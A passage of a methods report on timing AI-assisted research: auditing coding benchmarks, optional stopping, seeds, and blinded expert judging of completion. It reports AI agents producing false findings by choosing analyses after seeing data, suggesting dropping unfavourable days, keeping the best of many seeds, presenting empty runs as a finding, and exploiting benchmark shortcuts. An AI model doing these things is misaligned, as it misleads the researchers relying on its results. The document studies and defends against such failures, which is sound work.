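| The tasks represent only a narrow part of the work | Supports the conclusion |
| Future models train on the published answers | None, because it happens after release |
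| Future models all score near the maximum | None, because it happens after release |

The original SWE-bench had reached the first of these endpoints, but reviewers then rejected two-thirds of the problems they examined. A trial that counted the task as finished at that point would give full credit for a mostly unusable evaluation.

Readers can misinterpret an evaluation's score even after an audit has approved every task. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from a single project, Django, and that annotators estimated about 90% of the fixes would take an experienced engineer under an hour. They conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects by itself. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can design a new system, or even that it can produce changes a project would merge,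 since maintainers often reject code that passes its tests.

The audit can even make this problem worse. Removing every vaguely described issue makes the scoring fairer, but it also leaves out a kind of request that real engineers often get.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that evaluation builders define what they want to measure, measure only that, use a representative set of tasks and justify the link between the score and the claim. In a trial, builders would need to write down the claim before random assignment. Otherwise, a builder who runs short of time could reach the endpoint by weakening the claim from "this model is a better programmer" to "this model did better on these 40 problems", which needs hardly any evidence.

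### Acceptance tests

Much of an audit can consist of tests with a definite pass or fail.

The tests should accept solutions known to be correct. The builder needs such solutions from people who have seen only the task description. The original developer's fix shows that the environment works, but not that the tests are fair, because the developer wrote the tests to go with it. If the tests reject half of all correct approaches, one independent solution has a one-in-two chance of exposing the fault, and three have a seven-in-eight chance.

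The scoring should reject solutions known to be bad, such as an empty submission, a fix for only half the issue, or a fix that breaks something else. Without this check, lax scoring is easy to overlook. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%.

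Where people or AI judges do the scoring, two of them working separately should agree more often than chance would produce. Suppose each of two scorers fails 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time even if both ignored the answers completely. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these scorers agree on 91% of answers, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

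Scoring the same submission twice should give the same result. Epoch AI, for example, leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because they don't run reliably on its systems. A model's score will vary somewhat between runs, so the builder has to report by how much. The setup also has to stay fixed, because changing it can shift scores enough to hide most differences between models. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a different *scaffold*, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands.

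Finally, shortcuts should not earn a passing score. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes any project history dated after each issue, since that history contains the fix. A builder can also tell an AI agent to get a passing score by any means except doing the task, then read what it tried. To check for memorised answers, the builder can give a model the task's title and see whether it can supply the rest.

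### Writing is quicker to speed up than checking

An AI system can draft a task, a solution and a set of tests in minutes. Checking them takes longer because the checker has to consider solutions that nobody has written yet, including correct ones that the tests might reject. A wrong solution can also pass if the model misread the issue and repeated the misreading in both the solution and the tests.

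Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line work. An adversarial agent also attacked the tasks. Suppose a builder needs two hours to write a task and three to check it without AI, but 15 minutes and two hours with AI. For 100 tasks, the speedup is 8x if timing stops when the code runs (200 hours against 25), but 2.2x if it stops after the check (500 against 225).

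The gap between writing and checking may be closing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), a study of papers that evaluate public policies, found that the share of errors AI detected rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. The 99% comes from the part of the benchmark where each paper has one error, which is probably easier than auditing a whole evaluation. But AI is also finding serious faults in whole evaluations. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them.

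People still have to check the questions that automated methods flag as faulty. Stanford University (2025) described a method that combines statistics with a language model to find faulty questions, and 84% of the questions it flagged across nine benchmarks were faulty. This saves reviewers a lot of time, but about one flag in six is a false alarm, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

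Better checking tools also change what it means to pass an audit, so in a trial the same auditors should use the same tools on every evaluation, whichever arm it came from. Otherwise, the more careful arm could appear slower, as it could with tests of a circuit's completeness.

### Charging later repairs to the original task

Some faults will get through any audit. As with merged code, a trial can add the time spent on later repairs to the original task's time, if the repairs are made within a fixed *follow-up period* after acceptance. In the example of 100 tasks, suppose the evaluation built without AI later needs 10 hours of repairs and the one built with AI needs 60. The speedup then falls from 2.2x to 1.8x (510 hours without AI against 285 with it).

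It would be better to schedule a second audit, say 90 days after acceptance, and spend the same number of hours on every evaluation than to wait for users to complain. Complaints can come late. Brand and Denain published their check of SWE-bench Verified ten months after its release, and OpenAI's audit came eight months after that. An evaluation that nobody uses would also look perfect, because it would attract no complaints.

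The protocol also has to specify which repairs count. A repair should count if the fault existed at acceptance, even if nobody could reasonably have spotted it, because the aim is to measure what it takes to build a working evaluation. Such faults include shortcuts that only a later model finds. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break an Epoch AI benchmark that uses a board game. Auditors should test every evaluation with the same models, even evaluations built months apart, so that both arms are treated fairly. New features and replacements for tasks that leaked after release are new work and should not count. Builders should make repairs under their original assignment, because a no-AI builder who uses AI for repairs no longer provides a clean comparison.

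Some evaluations have too many flaws to be worth repairing. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months later, the company estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If something similar happens during follow-up, investigators should change the result from finished to failed. If they only added the few hours spent on abandoned repairs to the completion time, a useless evaluation would look like one that was finished quickly.

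Auditors need records to do any of this. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the requirements hidden in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Such records are often missing. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it lacked the information to reach a verdict on four.

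### A specimen endpoint for an evaluation build

Suppose a team wants an evaluation for the dosage refusals in the earlier examples. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Part of the protocol | Rule |
|---|---|
| Intended conclusion | One version of the model refuses harmless dosage questions less often than another, without answering more dangerous requests. |
| Tasks and human reference | 200 harmless questions and 100 dangerous requests. Two pharmacists, working separately, agree on which is which. |
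| Known answers | The scorer passes at least 95 of 100 good replies and fails at least 95 of 100 bad ones. People who haven't seen the scorer write both sets. |
| Agreement | κ between the scorer and a pharmacist is at least 0.8 on 200 replies from real models. |
| Stability | Over ten runs of one model, the standard deviation of the refusal rate is at most 2 percentage points. |
| Shortcuts | A model that answers everything, one that refuses everything and one that chats politely without giving a dose all fail. |
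| Audit | Outside reviewers find no faulty task in a random sample of 60. The builder may try three times, with a new sample each time. |
| Support for the conclusion | The staff find two models whose refusal rates differ by 10 points on 2,000 other questions from real users. The evaluation ranks them correctly in at least 19 of 20 runs. |
| Time limit | 80 hours of active human time. |
| Follow-up | After 90 days, auditors spend ten hours on the evaluation. Repair time counts towards the total. |

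Timing stops when a submission passes, as in the interpretability protocol, and the time staff spend checking goes in a separate total. The trial should also report when the code first ran, because the difference between the two times shows how much work came after the evaluation looked finished.

The audit rule is demanding. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a sample of 60 has less than a 5% chance of containing none of them, and a builder who repaired nothing would have about a 10% chance of passing within three tries. But an evaluation with only three faulty tasks out of 300 would fail its first try about half the time. A team that can accept a few bad questions could allow one faulty task per sample, as long as it decides this before any builder starts.

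## When an experiment has enough data

An investigator who tests after every batch of data and stops at the first statistically significant result will report false findings more often than the significance threshold suggests. That threshold, usually a P value below 5%, applies to a single test. Statisticians call this practice *optional stopping*. Statistical significance is appealing as a completion endpoint because a computer can check it, and because experimenters, unlike builders of evaluations, usually have no answers already known to be good or bad to test against.

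### How repeated looks add up

If a treatment has no effect and an investigator tests the data halfway through the experiment and again at the end, the first test gives a false positive 5% of the time. In another 3.3% of experiments, only the second test does, so the total chance of a false positive is 8.3%. It would be 9.75% if the two tests used separate data, but the second test reuses the data from the first, so their results often agree.

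Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how this total grows with the number of looks at the data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a 5% test:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

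Other calculations also show that looking at the data repeatedly raises the false-positive rate. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report that McPherson later calculated a rate of nearly 20% for ten looks. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which five looks produced a rate of up to 14.3%. It also notes that repeated looks make a real effect easier to detect, which helps explain why people take them.

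The table assumes no real effect, equally spaced looks, and normally distributed measurements with a known spread. Pocock found broadly similar results for other kinds of data, but results can differ for very small samples. If someone tests a fair coin for bias after every toss, the false-positive rate after ten tosses is only 5.5%, according to *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Five heads in a row aren't significant at the 5% level, so the first five looks can't produce a false positive. By 50 tosses the rate is 17%. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the same case and got 5.7% and 17.3%.

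Some statisticians object to counting errors this way, because inferences based on likelihoods or posterior probabilities don't depend on why the investigator stopped collecting data. Their objection supports reporting a different statistic, but an ordinary 5% test run ten times as the data accumulate still has more than a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

### Three better stopping rules

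The simplest remedy is a *fixed sample*. The investigator chooses the number of observations in advance and tests once, at the end. A common formula for the number in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observations and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ. The drawback is that the investigator has to keep going even if the answer is obvious halfway through.

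A *group-sequential* design lets the investigator stop early while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The investigator fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each one. Pocock's p-value threshold for each look is 0.0294 with two looks, 0.0158 with five, and 0.0106 with ten.

Pocock illustrates this with data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the organisers had planned five looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The P value was about 0.039, which would be significant in a single test but is above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks. He calls the difference interesting but inconclusive.

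Another set of thresholds, named after O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict early and relaxes later. For five looks at the data, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. By that standard, the lymphoma result would barely count as significant. Both sets are legitimate, but choosing between them after seeing the data reintroduces the problem of optional stopping.

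The third rule is to stop when the *estimate is precise enough*, for example when its 95% confidence interval extends no more than h on either side. If σ is known, this takes

n = 2 × (1.96 × σ/h)²

observations in each group. The size of the effect doesn't appear in the formula, so a favourable result can't end the experiment sooner than an unfavourable one. In practice, the investigator has to estimate σ from the same data, and an early batch that happens to be unusually uniform can end the experiment too soon. A minimum sample size reduces this risk.

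Stopping when the interval excludes zero is the same as stopping when the result is significant. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) discusses a related case, in which someone keeps adding runs until a confidence bound falls below the significance level. The paper suggests using *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often someone checks the results. These are wider than ordinary intervals, so they need more data to reach the same precision.

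### Finishing whatever the result

A *registered report* applies the same idea to a whole study. Journals review it in two stages (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). In the first, reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether or not the results support the hypothesis, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* sets a minimum of 80% power for the main analyses, which excludes studies that would collect too little data to reliably detect the effect they are testing for.

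A trial of AI assistance can use this definition almost unchanged. The experiment is finished when the investigator has completed the approved runs and analysis and written a defensible interpretation. Reaching a finding of "no detectable difference" takes as much work as reaching a positive one, so investigators in either arm can't finish sooner by being lucky or less critical.

Approval also separates designing an experiment from carrying it out. A trial should time the two separately, because AI may help a great deal with design and very little with execution. If timing starts only after approval, the trial leaves out the time people spent on design.

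### Random seeds and sample size

A *random seed* is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order in which a model sees its data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce noticeably different models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model on documents about overdoses makes it refuse harmless questions about dosage. They train some models with the documents and some without, then compare refusal rates.

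The sample size here is the number of training runs, not the number of questions. Suppose refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the investigator trains one model of each kind and asks each 10,000 questions. If the documents have no effect and models refuse about half the questions, a test that treats the questions as the sample will show a significant difference about 80% of the time. The difference between those two models is real, but it comes from the seeds. If an AI agent asks each model another 10,000 questions overnight, the test becomes more likely to attribute a seed difference to the documents.

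The fixed-sample formula gives 10 seeds per version to detect a difference of 5 points. Twelve would be safer, because the standard deviation is an estimate. Five would give only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference, but samples that small have been common. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at 18 papers from a 2022 machine-learning conference that tested reinforcement-learning programs on simulated robots. Eleven used only three to five runs.

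AdaStop is a group-sequential test for experiments like these. In one example, researchers run each program five times, test for differences, and add five more runs at a time up to a maximum of 30. On one task, ten runs of each program were enough to distinguish a program called SAC from two others. The comparison with a third program went to 30 runs without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and this third program as performing equally, but failing to find a difference does not establish that they do.

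### Searching through analyses

In optional stopping, an investigator adds data until the result is significant. An investigator can also keep the data fixed and change the analysis, by trying another outcome, another subgroup or another way of excluding outliers. With AI, each attempt takes little effort, and there is now good evidence that agents search in this way when the task leaves the choice of analysis open.

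Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The analyses themselves were therefore sound, and the false findings arose because the agents chose analyses after seeing the data.

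The researchers could partly correct the problem by rerunning the agent on hundreds of smaller samples to see how much its choice depended on the result. This cut the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it also made real effects harder to detect. When the researchers added a modest real effect on employment, the corrected test found it 49.5% of the time, while a test specified in advance, which doesn't need the reruns, found it 78.8% of the time.

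Agents told to look for a particular result don't always find it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes two agents told to choose the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, changes small enough to be chance. The question was narrower than an open request for a finding, which probably left the agents less room to search. The instruction mainly affected their verdicts. For example, one agent more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. This is a reason to fix the rule for the conclusion in advance, as well as the calculation.

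People also search for significant results when they have AI assistance. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that some Meta staff asked the company's experiment agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or to justify removing an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days. Daley and colleagues don't say how common this was, but Meta now audits sessions for it.

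Seeds offer the same opportunity. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that an Anthropic research agent tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. In the overdose example, the best of 20 seeds would on average be about 7.5 points better than a typical run, even if the change being tested had no effect.

None of these studies timed people with and without AI, so we can only predict how this would affect a measured speedup. Suppose there is no real effect, each new analysis has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, and an analysis takes four hours without AI and 15 minutes with it. The first significant result would take 20 analyses on average, or 80 hours without AI and 5 hours with it. A trial that ended tasks at that point would report a 16x speedup, although the results would be false positives. Real analyses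 of one dataset overlap, so the search would usually take longer, but AI would still speed it up.

### A specimen endpoint for an experiment

For the overdose experiment, a protocol might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the protocol | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Fine-tune one named model with and without the overdose documents. Everything else stays the same. |
| Number of runs | 12 for each version. The staff issue the seeds after approving the plan. |
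| Outcome | The share of 500 fixed, harmless dosage questions that each model fails to answer, scored by a named AI model with a fixed prompt. |
| Analysis | One comparison of the two sets of 12 scores, after all the runs end, with a 95% confidence interval from a t-test. |
| Failed runs | After a hardware fault, restart with the same seed. If training goes wrong and the model produces nonsense, keep its score. |
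| Conclusion | State whether the interval excludes zero and whether it excludes a 5-point difference. "Inconclusive" is an acceptable answer. |
| Completion | The staff reproduce the interval from the raw scores and logs, and a blinded judge finds that the conclusion follows from it. |
| Time limit | 40 hours of active human time. Extra analyses go in a separate section and have their own clock. |

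With 12 runs of each version and a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval will extend about 3.4 points either side of the estimate. An estimated difference of 1 point would therefore rule out a 5-point effect, while an estimate of 3 points would leave both zero and 5 points possible. The task is finished in either case, and any runs the team adds to get a firmer answer are part of a new task.

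The rule for failed runs matters because the documents themselves might make training less stable, in which case dropping every failed run would hide part of their effect. Keeping a failed run may make the interval too wide to be useful, so the report should also give the result without it, labelled as a secondary analysis.

Choosing the scoring model in advance closes another loophole. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect an analysis that relies on a language model, because a researcher could privately try several models and prompts, then register the combination that gave the preferred answer. Here the staff can choose the scorer and check it on replies from unrelated models before any training begins.

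The staff also need the full logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could spot bad practice, such as selective reporting, in research by automated systems. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, and 74% with the logs and code as well.

An investigator whose runs are expensive could add one early test after six seeds for each version, using Pocock's threshold of 0.0294 for both the early and final tests. For a trial of AI assistance, the fixed number of seeds is probably better, because stopping early saves mostly computer time and makes the length of the task depend partly on luck.

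The plan also needs a rule for bugs, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the result they expected, as Einstein and de Haas did. It should list the checks on the code and data, and the investigator should complete them before seeing which version refused more. If a bug turns up later, the investigator should correct it, repeat every run it affected in both versions, and report the results from before and after the correction.

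## Expert judges who decide when research is finished

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a sprint at Microsoft in which twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, using Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and logged what the team did with the AI's output. The teams accepted the output in one of the 33 logged interactions and modified it in five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

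Somebody may still have checked those 27 outputs, because observers could log only the decisions that a team made in the open and may have been too busy to log them all. But two of the teams separately said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one team stopped using AI to design its experiment about half an hour in.

### What a draft at a deadline leaves open

All three teams stopped at minute 100 because the session ended, so their stopping time doesn't measure how fast they worked. Nobody scored the quality of their work, which might have been publishable, a day short of publishable, or wrong. An automated pipeline given the same problem also produced a complete draft before the session ended, with no human involved, so having a draft is a very low standard for completion.

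No team worked without AI, so the sprint can't show how much AI sped up the work or whether it caused the skipped checks. People with 100 minutes to get from an idea to a paper would probably skip checks even without AI, though they might have less to check. Sankaran and Banerjee accept this and offer the sprint only as a source of hypotheses.

Expert judges could have supplied the missing endpoint by reading each team's work as it stood at 40, 70 and 100 minutes and identifying the first version, if any, that met a written standard. Getting judges to apply such a standard reliably is difficult, and three recent studies of AI-assisted work tried to do it in very different ways.

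### Scoring completeness and validity separately

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a hiring assessment for which applicants had several days. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to predict it. It might define a likely leaver as someone who works more than 50 hours a week, then predict leaving from hours worked. The resulting accuracy is high but doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will leave.

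The graders gave each participant's notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) up to two points on each of eight items. Four covered completeness, such as whether the code ran from start to finish, and four covered validity, such as whether the model avoided this circularity. The two kinds of score often differed. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 were circular, and none of the participants who produced them noticed. One designer sent the agent two prompts, got full marks for completeness, and scored zero on questions about how the analysis worked. The seven people who best understood their own work had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others.

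If a trial ended the task when the notebook was complete, people who had handed most of the thinking to the agent would finish fastest, and most of their results would be wrong. Also requiring the results to be valid would fix that, provided the judges can recognise valid results.

The study offers little evidence on whether experts can agree about the quality of the notebooks. Two experts split the rubric items between them and checked scores an AI model had drafted, so their scores can't show how often two experts would agree. Ma and colleagues report kappas of 0.84 and 0.65, but these measure agreement about how participants worked with the agent, not about notebook quality.

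### Rating each stage blind

The second study, *Dr. Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a workspace of the same name that runs a coding agent and records its tasks, decisions and files. The study compared work that seven PhD researchers did with Dr. Claw, with ordinary AI assistants and without AI. Raters who didn't know which tools had been used scored the output of three stages (ideation, experiment and publication) from 1 to 5, with a different rubric for each. The experiment rubric covered the setup, the correctness of the analysis and the quality of the interpretation. Work done with Dr. Claw had the highest average rating at every stage, and work done without AI had the lowest.

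The raters were blinded, but the work they rated wasn't comparable across conditions. The researchers did new, logged tasks with Dr. Claw after three weeks of free use, while the other two conditions relied on tasks they remembered from the past month. Of the six comparisons between Dr. Claw's ratings and the alternatives, only the one with no AI at the publication stage was significant after correction (P = 0.047). With seven people and a correction for three comparisons, 0.047 is the lowest value the test can produce, so even a unanimous result would barely have been significant. Song and colleagues don't report how many raters there were or how often they agreed.

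Song and colleagues also measured completeness without judges, using a program that checked whether studies by AI agents working alone contained each of 21 expected elements. The agents included 95% of them inside Dr. Claw and 87% outside it, and most of the difference came from limitations sections, subgroup analyses and real citations. The measure counts components and doesn't check correctness, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent can get credit for a limitations section that misses the most important limitation.

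### Would you accept this from an employee?

The third study used a standard that people already apply. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI had proposed judging how well AI does tasks that people do regularly. This year it tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including research design, short research reports and graphics. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee.

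*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items Epoch AI would use to assess an employee's work. A model has to meet all of them before a task can be handed over to it. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

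One of the failures shows why an average score is a poor endpoint. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models. Under a rubric, that report could earn credit for a clear question, working code and tidy charts and still be useless to anyone who acted on its conclusion.

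One problem with requiring 100% is that people's work also gets sent back, as METR found with human-written pull requests. The Epoch AI summary does not report employees' scores on the same tasks or the level of agreement between graders, so it is hard to tell how often a competent person would reach 100% on the first attempt.

A trial could separate the essential requirements from the rest, which would make it less strict without using an average. The freelancing company Upwork did this with 322 jobs that people had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each criterion critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job could count as complete only if the work met every critical criterion. For the refusal investigation, testing the proposed cause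 by changing it would be critical, and a readable chart would be optional.

None of these three studies shows how often two experts, reading the same piece of research separately, would agree that it is finished. Evidence from peer review suggests that agreement could be low. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewers and found an average kappa of 0.17, which is little better than chance. Reviewers usually have to decide whether a paper is important as well as sound, often without a detailed standard, so judges in a trial should agree more often, but the trial would have to measure by how much.

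### Committees that decide whether an event happened

Medical trials have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has had a heart attack, so many large trials appoint an *endpoint committee* of specialists to decide. A local doctor reports a suspected event, and staff collect the test results and remove anything that reveals the treatment. Two specialists then typically judge the case separately against a written definition. If they disagree, a third specialist or the full committee decides. The committee also decides when the event happened, which is the judgment a trial of speed needs.

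Experts often disagree about individual cases, but these disagreements usually have little effect on a trial's conclusion. Mahaffey and colleagues (2001) reviewed PURSUIT, a trial of a heart drug, and found that the committee and the local doctors disagreed on about 20% of some 5,000 suspected heart attacks. A Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) compared committees with local assessors across 47 trials and found that the estimated treatment effects were the same on average, with a ratio of 1.00 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

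The likely explanation is that the mistakes fell about equally on both arms. If assessors miss one heart attack in ten whichever drug the patient took, each arm's count is too low but the ratio between them is about right. This is encouraging for trials of AI assistance only if judges are equally likely to misjudge work done with and without AI. Their error rates could differ because an AI system may well write the report that the judges read, whereas a drug doesn't write the patient's test results.

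### Stopping when new data add little

Qualitative researchers, who study things like interviews and field notes, have a stopping rule called *saturation*. They label the ideas in each interview with codes, and they stop collecting data when new interviews no longer add anything to the analysis. Glaser and Strauss introduced the rule in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967).

In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) used interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria to test how soon further interviews add little new. The first six interviews produced 73% of the codes that they eventually applied to the 30 Ghanaian interviews, and the first twelve produced 92%. So in a fairly uniform group with a focused set of questions, this point can come early and be easy to see.

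The stopping point also depends on what counts as new. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) looked at 25 interviews and found that nine were enough to identify the range of issues, but they needed 16 to 24 to understand those issues fully. Two careful researchers with the same interviews could therefore stop at very different points.

A trial could try the same rule on an interpretability investigation, ending the task when five checks in a row leave the explanation unchanged. But AI makes it easy to run many nearly identical checks. Suppose the explanation is incomplete, and each check an investigator designs by hand has a 20% chance of exposing a gap. Five in a row will then find nothing 33% of the time. If an agent produces small variations on one check, each with a 5% chance of exposing the gap, five in a row will find nothing 77% of the time. The investigator using AI would therefore be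 more likely to stop early, before finding the gap.

Saturation is still useful as evidence for a judge. Before anyone starts work, the trial's staff could list several kinds of check that a good explanation should survive, and the judge could ask whether the latest checks of each kind changed anything. Someone with no reason to want the work to be over would then decide when to stop.

### Judging saved versions of the work

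A trial can time open-ended research by having a committee apply a written definition of completion to a record of how the work developed, without knowing which trial group produced it. Unlike a list of milestones, this procedure doesn't require anyone to know the steps in advance.

Software saves a dated copy of all the investigator's work after every two hours of active human time. Half-finished notes are hard to judge, so the investigator also updates a one-page statement of the current answer and the evidence for it. Time spent on these pages is timed separately. Otherwise, writing them would favour the AI arm, since AI can draft a page like this in a minute.

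Judging begins only after the investigator thinks the work is done or reaches the time limit. This prevents investigators from resubmitting work until a panel happens to like it. A mistaken pass also affects only the recorded time, because by then the investigator has already gone on to improve the answer.

Next, the staff hide which arm each piece of work came from. They remove tool names and chat logs and put every one-page statement into the same format and length. Matching the length matters because differences in length can reveal the arm. In a Cambridge-led study of AI marking, reported by 张 (2026) in *AI与人*, AI-written comments on student essays were three to eight times as long as those from human markers. Once the researchers had cut the comments to the same length, staff and students could hardly tell which were which. When the readers learned which comments came from AI, they valued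 them less. Hiding the arm should prevent this prejudice. Research reports may be harder to disguise than short comments, so the staff should ask the judges to guess the arm of each piece of work. If the judges are right much more than half the time, the arm has not been hidden well enough.

Three judges then separately compare each version with the written standard. For the refusal investigation, the standard might require that the answer names a cause, that changing this cause stops the refusals, that the model still refuses dangerous requests, and that a colleague could choose a fix without redoing the analysis. A version passes if at least two judges accept it, and the completion time is the date of the first version that passes. If none passes, the task is censored at the time limit, or treated as abandoned if the investigator gave up. The judges see the versions in random order because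 a judge who knows that a version is the last of eleven will expect it to be good.

### How often a panel passes bad work

Taking the first version that passes gives the panel many chances to make the same kind of mistake. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of inadequate work, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of the three accept an inadequate version is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

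That sounds safe. But if an investigator saves ten inadequate versions before producing an adequate one, and the panel's mistakes on them are also independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ = 0.25, or 25%.

Repeated significance tests are unreliable for the same reason. The risk also grows quickly with each judge's error rate. If each judge wrongly accepts 20% of inadequate work, perhaps because AI has polished the prose, the panel passes 10.4% of inadequate versions, and the chance that it passes at least one of ten rises to 67%.

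How much judges' errors distort the measured speedup depends mainly on whether the error rates differ between the arms. In the earlier example, the investigator reached an adequate answer after 20 hours without AI and 18 hours with it, a speedup of 1.1x. If the judges review a version every two hours, they see nine inadequate versions without AI and eight with it. We assume that adequate versions always pass.

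| Judges' rate of wrong acceptance | Average recorded time without AI | Average recorded time with AI | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both arms | 17.7 hours | 16.1 hours | 1.1x |
| 20% in both arms | 12.8 hours | 12.1 hours | 1.1x |
| 10% without AI, 20% with AI | 17.7 hours | 12.1 hours | 1.5x |

When the judges are equally lenient with both arms, the recorded times can be hours too short while the estimated speedup stays about right. This seems to have happened in the heart trials. But if polish makes the judges lenient only in the AI arm, a tool that saves a tenth of the time appears to save about a third.

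Neither assumption of independence is realistic, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions. Successive versions of a report share most of their content, so a judge who recognizes that the first is inadequate will probably recognize that the second is too. If the panel's error rate per version is 2.8%, this makes the risk over ten versions lower than 25%. But judges also miss some of the same flaws, so the panel passes more than 2.8% of inadequate versions. If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge and passes 10%.

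Ma and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind. Their 20 participants reviewed a flawed notebook without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted a tool. Nobody noticed that the text described a correlation as negative when the reported figure, −0.005, was practically zero. The participants tended to catch mistakes that were visible in the text and miss those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. They had little time and most weren't data scientists. A panel of specialists should do better, but adding more judges won't help if they all miss the same kind of mistake.

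### Making a wrong pass less likely

Several changes to the voting rule reduce the risk. The last column of this table shows how much adequate work each rule rejects, assuming that each judge wrongly rejects 20% of it.

| Rule | Chance that one of ten inadequate versions passes (judges accept 10%) | Same chance (judges accept 20%) | Chance that an adequate version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 65% | 89% | 80% |
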